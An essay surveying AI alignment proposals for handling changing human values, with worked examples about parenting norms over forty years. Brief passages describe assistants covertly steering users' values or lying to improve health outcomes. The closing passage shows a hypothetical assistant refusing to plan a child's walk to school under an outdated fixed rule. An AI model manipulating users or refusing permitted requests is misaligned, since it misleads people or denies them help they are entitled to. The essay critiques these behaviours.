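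Even with millions of users, the threshold may be harder to pass than it looks. Qiu and colleagues point out that trust in each individual tends to fall as a group grows, and that people can check facts for themselves. The result is also about questions with a correct answer. On questions of value, the loop might make people more alike and more certain, but we can't conclude from the mathematics that their answers are wrong.

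In a simulation, 100 copies of a small language model each started with an opinion taken from an online debating forum. They repeatedly consulted an "authority", another copy of the model that had been given all their opinions. On all four topics tested, the opinions converged near one end of the scale. This shows that the loop can work, but it is weak evidence about people, because copies of one model probably have similar leanings, and real users have families, newspapers and experiences that their chatbot has no information about.

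Qiu and colleagues also looked for signs of lock-in in a year of records covering about 838,000 conversations between users and ChatGPT models. They measured the variety of ideas about morality, politics and religion in what users wrote. This variety fell over time among people using GPT-4 but rose among those using GPT-3.5. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at each of the three model updates they could test. When they followed the heaviest users individually, variety fell after updates on all six measures, but only two of the declines were statistically significant.

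The researchers call this evidence preliminary, because something else may have changed at the same time as the models. Variety in what people write to a chatbot is also only an indirect measure of variety in what they value. Users might raise fewer moral questions but still disagree about them as much as before.

Still, the hypothesis describes a route to lock-in that does not require censorship. When Southern states banned abolitionist pamphlets, people at least knew the pamphlets existed. If an AI gradually stopped mentioning an unpopular argument because its users had stopped raising it, few people would notice that the argument was missing.

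### Governing the influence

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue that AI systems cannot avoid shaping what people want, so developers should take responsibility for how their systems do it. They propose aligning AI to how a person's preferences develop over time, not to the preferences the person has at one moment. This development should be coherent, rest on sound beliefs and be protected against manipulation. The person should endorse it on reflection and become better able to cope with uncertainty as a result of it.

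They use "preferences" broadly and divide them into layers. Short-term wants change quickly, practical goals and a person's sense of identity last longer, and abstract values such as security and benevolence are relatively persistent. They also hold that people form preferences partly by acting on them and by using tools. After making a choice, for example, people often like the chosen option more and the rejected one less. Even asking about a preference can affect it. People favour a medical treatment more when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, although the two figures are equivalent.

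Considering the path by which values changed helps with cases that the scores alone could not settle. Bob's conversion depends on false beliefs, while Diana can know exactly what the trainer is doing and why. Distinguishing between layers of values helps with Alice's case, because her assistant satisfied a short-term want by weakening a longer-term commitment.

But the conditions can conflict. Suppose Martin joins a strict church after a year of careful thought, then asks his assistant about its history and learns that its founder was a fraud. His beliefs become more accurate, but for a while his life may be much less coherent, and he may wish he had never asked. The developers would have to decide whether accuracy or coherence matters more.

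The proposal would also give developers a lot of power. Kanwal and Tran point out that societies already shape preferences on purpose, through moral education and anti-smoking campaigns. But parents and voters have some control over schools and health agencies, while a private company could change how its assistant guides millions of people without asking any of them. A company trying to make its users more reflective could easily start treating agreement with the company as a sign of reflection.

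Governing an assistant's influence also requires measuring it. Carroll and colleagues define influence by comparing how a person changes with how that person would have changed if the system had done nothing. Velez and colleagues could make a similar comparison because they assigned people at random, but everyone in their experiment used a chatbot, so they measured the effect of the covert instruction rather than the effect of using a chatbot at all. If nearly everyone has used an assistant since childhood, researchers will struggle to find comparable people who have not. They could ask some users to stop using theirs for a year, but those users would keep the values they formed while using it.

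## Targets that combine fixed and revisable parts

An assistant that only meets human needs has little to offer on most requests, and one that only follows endorsed values can help users act cruelly when their values allow it. Several recent proposals try to avoid both problems by fixing a small part of the target and setting a rule for how the rest may change. Many countries' legal systems work this way, with a few constitutional provisions that are very hard to amend and ordinary laws that a simple majority can replace. The proposals differ mainly in whether they fix a set of standards, a procedure, a role or a way of describing values.

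Someone still has to interpret whatever designers fix. Razeghi (2026) argues in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* that general principles rarely determine how to apply them, and cites findings that in much of the preference-training data, the stated principles conflict or favour neither answer. Abstract wording makes interpretation harder. Tzeng and Dignum (2025) point out in *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* that two people who both appeal to the good of the community can disagree about a polluting factory, one defending it for the jobs it brings and the other opposing it for the pollution.

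### A floor of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness

*Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (Kazeev and Phan, 2026) proposes a fixed "floor" for all AI systems. A system should be as competent as possible at solving the user's actual problem, subject to the constraints that it be accurate, honest and lawful.

Whether honesty is a constraint or one item in a total score matters when a lie would help. Suppose a treatment works for 60 percent of patients, but a man is more likely to take his pills if his AI assistant tells him it works for 90 percent. If honesty is one item in the score, a large enough gain in health would outweigh the lie. If honesty is a constraint, the assistant can't lie, however large the gain, and can only choose how to present the true figure. If no useful answer satisfies all the constraints, it declines to answer.

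Above a floor of fixed values, a system can adapt its language and manners to local custom. It can also adapt its advice where people disagree and no external test shows who is right, as with individualism and collectivism. For example, it could help one daughter install an alarm in her mother's house and help another bring her mother home to live with her. It would help neither daughter bribe an official for a place in a nursing home, even where bribes are normal.

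Critics say this floor is itself a product of Western culture. Kazeev and Phan grant that they argue from within a tradition, but reply that the floor differs from other values in how it can be checked. People can check accuracy against reality, competence against results, honesty against what the system itself represents as true, and lawfulness against how predictably and impartially rules apply. Questions about gender roles have no such external test. Kazeev and Phan add that accurate information and predictable rules help people reach almost any goal.

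This reply works best for accuracy. An external check can show that an assistant lied to a dying man, but not that the lie was wrong, so making honesty a constraint is a moral choice. The reply works even less well for lawfulness, because a government could enforce a ban on gay employees with perfect predictability. Kazeev and Phan do not claim that every law is just, and they would keep separate safety limits on lawful but harmful requests. But those limits rest on a concern about harm, which is not part of their floor.

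Physical punishment of children shows why this gap matters. Kazeev and Phan cite estimates that about 80 percent of children aged 2 to 14 worldwide experience violent discipline in a given month, and that about 30 percent of adults think physical punishment is necessary. They argue that AI systems should not endorse such views. Yet hitting a child at home is lawful in more than 130 jurisdictions, and an assistant could accurately and honestly explain how to do it. To be accurate, it would have to mention the evidence of harm, but a parent who only wanted quick obedience could ignore that. To rule out the advice, the floor would have to include protection from serious harm.

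The floor is also partly revisable. Kazeev and Phan accept that customers would abandon an assistant that refused to write sales pitches, so they would let it write them but not invent testimonials. They want developers to enforce honesty more strictly than society does, and to tighten the standard when they can. Developers would also publish each version of the floor with their reasons, so that researchers, regulators and affected communities could challenge it.

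### Fair processes and good assistants

Designers could instead fix the procedure that produces the standards. Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling take this approach in *A Matter of Principle?* (2025). In the abstract, listed on PhilPeople, they object that neither "follow human intentions" nor "be helpful, honest and harmless" gives enough guidance to systems used in many settings. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, describes their alternative as aligning AI with principles that come from a fair process, since people will keep disagreeing about values. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* similarly favours principles that people reach through fair deliberation and actively endorse, and allows these principles to vary with local custom.

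A fair process could give people who lose an argument a reason to accept the result, but current methods may not do this. MINT's *Paper in AI & Society (2025)* summarises an argument by Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov that crowdsourcing, human feedback and written constitutions all fail to justify an AI's answers on questions where people reasonably disagree.

Kazeev and Phan reply that if the participants hold cruel views, the procedure may approve them. Americans deliberating in 1950 might well have voted to keep gay people out of government. A defender could say that the process was unfair because gay employees could not speak openly without risking their jobs. That is a good answer, but it requires someone to decide in advance whose absence makes a process unfair. Young children, for example, cannot take part in most deliberations about how to raise them.

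In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024) propose fixing the AI system's role. They argue that a system should meet the standards appropriate to its role, so a general-purpose assistant should meet the standards of a good assistant. Training already works partly this way. Raters who compare two answers for helpfulness usually judge them by a standard rather than report which one they would enjoy.

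In their account, a good assistant admits that it may not know what its user values, and does not pretend to know the best option when a choice is hard. It lets the user's values change through exploration, reflection or even drift, without manipulating or restricting them, and it may refuse to harm other people. If Ruth's granddaughter asked whether to adopt a child, a good assistant would help her learn what she could and leave the decision to her, rather than calculate how much weight to give her future self. The role therefore specifies how the assistant should behave while someone's values are changing, but not which values should win.

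Standards for a role can change too. In 1950 many American doctors thought a good doctor should hide a cancer diagnosis from the patient. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues expect society to decide together what makes a good assistant, so the role needs its own rule for revising its standards. For judgements about harm, they suggest sometimes giving more weight to the people most directly affected than to the majority. This would have helped the cancer patients only if they had been consulted.

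### Recording which values people judge wiser

Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman propose a more detailed rule for revision in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* They build a "moral graph", a network of values in which an arrow from one value to another means that most people judged the second wiser in a given context.

In this network, a value is a short list of what a person pays attention to when making a choice, rather than a single word such as "honesty". For someone choosing where to have dinner with an old friend, the list might include whether the restaurant is quiet enough for a close conversation, but not a purely practical matter such as whether it is open. One value is wiser than another if a person who learns to choose by it no longer needs the other, because the new value clarifies what was important about the old one or balances it with something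 else.

Klingefjord and his co-authors tested the method on a representative sample of 500 Americans. Each participant chose one of three questions that a user might ask a chatbot, including one from a parent whose ten-year-old refuses to do his homework and spends all his time at the computer. GPT-4 interviewed the participants and wrote up their values. It then showed each participant three stories in which someone moved from one value to another, and asked whether the person in each story had become wiser.

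The resulting graph had 85 values and 100 arrows, and the judgements contradicted one another in only one small loop. About 89 percent of participants felt well represented, and 89 percent thought their own value had ended up in a fair position.

To find the wisest values, the researchers used PageRank, a method designed for ranking web pages. With a common setting, each value's score is

score = 0.15 + 0.85 × sum of (score of each value it improves on ÷ number of arrows leaving that value)

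Suppose four values each have one arrow to "guide the child", which has one arrow to "help the child understand why". Two other values each have one arrow to "keep the peace at home". The six starting values score 0.15 each. Guiding the child scores 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.60, or 0.66; keeping the peace scores about 0.41; and helping the child understand scores 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.66, or 0.71. Helping the child understand ranks first with only one arrow because it improves on a value that improves on four others. A simple count of arrows would rank guiding the child first.

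This ranking can bring out the values of people with relevant experience. On a question about abortion, the value most often expressed by women who had considered one rose in the ranking as more people took part. But GPT-4 wrote the stories to make each change look like a gain in wisdom, and people might have approved of equally persuasive stories about the reverse change. Researchers could test this by showing some participants the reversed stories. The sample was entirely American and included no ten-year-olds.

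*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) extends this work to "thick" models of value. These models specify what counts as a value and how values relate to one another, but not which values are right, much as a grammar restricts the form of a sentence but not its content. A change in values can count as an improvement if it corrects an error or omission, or introduces a broader value that explains when each of two conflicting values should come first. For example, respect for the other person might explain when to be honest and when to be tactful.

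Edelman and colleagues also want companies and governments to use such models, because institutions lose information about what people value. For example, a user's wish for friendship is measured as a count of daily users, and then as a company's revenue. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is still mostly theoretical. The approach also needs more than the right form of argument, because a bad change can look like a correction to the people making it. When Calhoun called slavery "a positive good", he thought he was correcting an earlier generation's mistake.

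| Proposal | Fixed part | Revisable part | How revision works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kazeev and Phan | Competence within accuracy, honesty and lawfulness | Manners and trade-offs above the floor | Adaptation to local values; public challenges to the floor |
| Gabriel and Keeling | A fair process | The principles it produces | The process reaches new principles |
| Zhi-Xuan and colleagues | The role of a good assistant | The user's values | Exploration and reflection without manipulation |
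| Klingefjord and his co-authors | What counts as a value, and as wiser | Which values rank highest in each context | Majorities judge possible changes |
| Edelman and colleagues | How values are structured | Their content | Step-by-step improvements |

### Learning from nine centuries of moral change

Designers might also learn a revision rule from history. *ProgressGym* further trained Meta's Llama 3 models on texts from one century at a time, from the thirteenth to the twenty-first, producing a small and a large model for each century (18 in all) to stand in for the people of the time. It then tested whether an AI that learns from each century's model in turn can keep up with moral change.

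In the first of three tests, an AI scores well if its values resemble those of the current century, as measured by questions covering 19 aspects of morality and worldview. The second gives more credit for resembling the values of later centuries. In the third, the AI's answers also influence the models representing each century, and the score depends on whether those models still change as values did in history.

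The simplest method retrains the AI on each new century's preferences. The others extend the recent trend one or two centuries ahead and train the AI on the forecast. The table gives scores for versions trained directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Higher scores are better, but they can't be compared across tests.

| Method | Following values | Predicting values | Influencing values |
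|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain on each century | 7.03 | 31.68 | 36.65 |
| Forecast one century ahead | 6.95 | 31.33 | 36.54 |
| Forecast two centuries ahead | 6.68 | 30.07 | 38.96 |

Retraining did best even at predicting values, which suggests that extending a trend is a poor way to anticipate moral change. But with another common training method, a version of the two-century forecast did best on the first two tests. The researchers call all these results exploratory.

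They also acknowledge that their century models reproduce historical trends only to a limited extent. Nearly all the texts are in English. Llama 3 had learned from modern texts before it was trained on the historical ones, so even its thirteenth-century version may contain traces of later morality. Although the researchers say they assume no direction of progress, an AI scores higher on two of their three tests if it resembles later centuries. On a similar test covering Virginia from 1782 to 1806, an AI would have scored higher for anticipating the new restrictions on freeing enslaved people.

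Later projects address parts of this. Talkie and Ranke-4B learned only from old texts, which greatly reduces the problem of modern knowledge. Tianyi Qiu, who led the work on *ProgressGym*, later looked for signs of lock-in in real conversations. Tomašev and colleagues modelled both sudden shocks to a society's values and gradual drift, and concluded that assistants should adapt.

### Whether models learn the value or a surface pattern

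A stable value cannot anchor an AI system if training teaches the system something else. Suppose that in 1950 Ruth always preferred advice that kept her children safe, and that all such advice happened to be stern. An assistant trained on her choices might learn to protect children, or it might learn only to give stern advice. Nobody could tell which it had learned until a case arose in which the safest advice was gentle.

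*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model learns a user's values or the surface features that appear with them. The model sees between 5 and 40 choices by an imaginary user who always prefers one value combined with one surface feature, such as avoiding harm in formal language, over another value with the opposite feature, such as justice in informal language. The benchmark then swaps the features, and the model must predict whether this user would choose avoiding harm in informal language or justice in formal language. The score is the share of predictions that match the user's preferred value, so guessing would score .50.

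The nine models averaged .30, and all scored below .50. Seeing more examples made almost no difference, and larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones. The models followed tradition (.51) and universalism (.42) more often than the other values. Telling them to follow the underlying value raised the average only to .33, and asking them to reason step by step lowered it to .25.

The examples fitted both explanations equally well, so following the surface feature was not strictly a mistake. Real choices are rarely so ambiguous. Even when the explicit instruction removed the ambiguity, the models still mostly followed the surface feature. They did well when the researchers told them which values the options expressed, so their main difficulty seems to have been working out the value from the choices.

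The nine models date from 2024 and early 2025, so these scores may not apply to current models, which are far more capable. The experiment also measured what models infer from examples in a prompt, not what they learn during training. Still, it suggests that developers could include training cases in which a value and its usual accompaniment do not appear together, such as stern advice that puts a child in danger. Developers should also check the answers a system gives its users, because Razeghi shows that audits based on a separate set of answers can miss failures.

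### Whether there is a target to fix

Großmann objects that human values do not define a unique, static target. People want different things, so someone has to choose whose values count. People's behaviour is incomplete evidence of what they want, and nobody can foresee every consequence of acting on those wants. For example, an AI system might help a drug company improve how a protein binds, and years later a new disease might turn out to depend on similar binding. Values also change, partly because of AI systems.

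Großmann considers two replies. Gabriel and Keeling can say that a fair process does not require a single set of values. Großmann finds this more plausible than looking for one correct set, but says that it only moves the problem to defining a fair process. Dai and Xiao argue that developers can manage conflicting objectives without resolving the conflict. Großmann agrees that developers can build useful systems this way, but points out that this requires repeated moral choices.

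Both of Großmann's answers are right, but they weaken a combined target less than a complete one. An anchor only has to rule out some bad answers, not identify the best answer to every question. Parents who disagree about almost everything else in raising children can agree that a child must not go hungry. The revisable part can also change over time. Designers still have to choose the anchor and its wording.

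### One norm over forty years

Suppose the families of one town use the same assistant for forty years. In year 1, nearly every parent believes that children must obey at once and should be beaten for defiance. By year 20, the town is divided. By year 40, most parents expect to explain their rules and think it is wrong to hit a child. In each of these years, a father asks the assistant how to get his ten-year-old son to leave the computer and do his homework.

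An assistant that aims only to meet people's needs would protect the boy's health, safety, education and close relationships. In year 1 it would refuse to recommend a beating if it had good evidence of the harm. If every expert it had learned from recommended beatings, it might recommend them too. But the boy's injuries and fear would count as evidence against that advice, so the assistant could improve before the town did.

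An assistant guided only by a list of human needs would fail on much of what these parents care about. In year 1 the father also wants his son to stand when adults enter the room and to call him "sir". In year 40 another father wants his son to help write the family's rules. Either household could meet the boy's needs, so the assistant would have little reason to help with either plan. It also could not determine how much say a ten-year-old should have, because lists of needs include autonomy but don't specify how much a child requires.

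An assistant that follows only endorsed values would help with both plans, but in year 1 it would also help with the beating. The father has thought about it, discussed it with his relatives, heard the objections, and still stands by it. Nobody has manipulated him. The boy objects, but he is not the user. Asking the boy again when he is forty might not help, because he will have grown up among people who believed the beatings did him good, and he may say the same.

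This assistant would change as the town did, though it might slow the town's change by acting on its users' old views. By year 40 it would no longer help with beatings, but that would be too late for the children who had already grown up. It would help again if crime frightened the town in year 41 and parents sincerely decided that children needed beating after all.

A combined target could fix two rules: the assistant must not help anyone seriously harm another person, including a child, and must not deceive its users. Each household would decide on bedtimes, manners and how far parents explain themselves. The assistant's default advice would follow the town's norms, but only after people had heard the evidence and those who grew up under the old norm had a say. Changing the two fixed rules would require a slow public process that included people outside the town.

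| Situation | Needs only | Endorsed values only | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1: the father wants to beat his son | Refuses if it has good evidence of harm | Helps | Refuses and suggests other ways to be strict |
| Year 1: he wants his son to call him "sir" | Has little reason to help | Helps | Helps |
| Year 20: neighbours disagree about obedience | Gives little guidance unless a need is at stake | Follows each household | Follows each household within the fixed rules |
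| Year 41: beating regains support | Refuses if it has good evidence of harm | Helps again | Refuses |

The combined target does better in these four situations, but it also has failures. In year 1, its developers would overrule nearly every parent in town. The father could switch to an assistant that would help him, and then the rule would not protect his son.

The meaning of "serious harm" could also change. In year 1 hardly anyone in the town would call a beating serious harm. By year 40 many parents would also use the phrase for humiliating a child in front of his friends. If the developers kept the town's year 1 meaning, the rule would never protect the boy. If they let the meaning follow local opinion, a town that went back to beating children could decide that beatings were not serious harm. They could tie the meaning to evidence about injury, fear and later mental health, but they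 would still have to decide how much fear was serious.

The developers might therefore make it easier to add protections than to remove them. That would guard against a return to beating, but it would also make mistaken protections hard to undo. Suppose that after a kidnapping in year 25, people decide that letting a ten-year-old walk to school alone exposes him to serious harm, and the developers add this to the fixed rules. By year 40 the danger has long passed, but when a mother asks the assistant to plan a safe route so that her son can learn to walk to school alone, it refuses, and she drives him instead.
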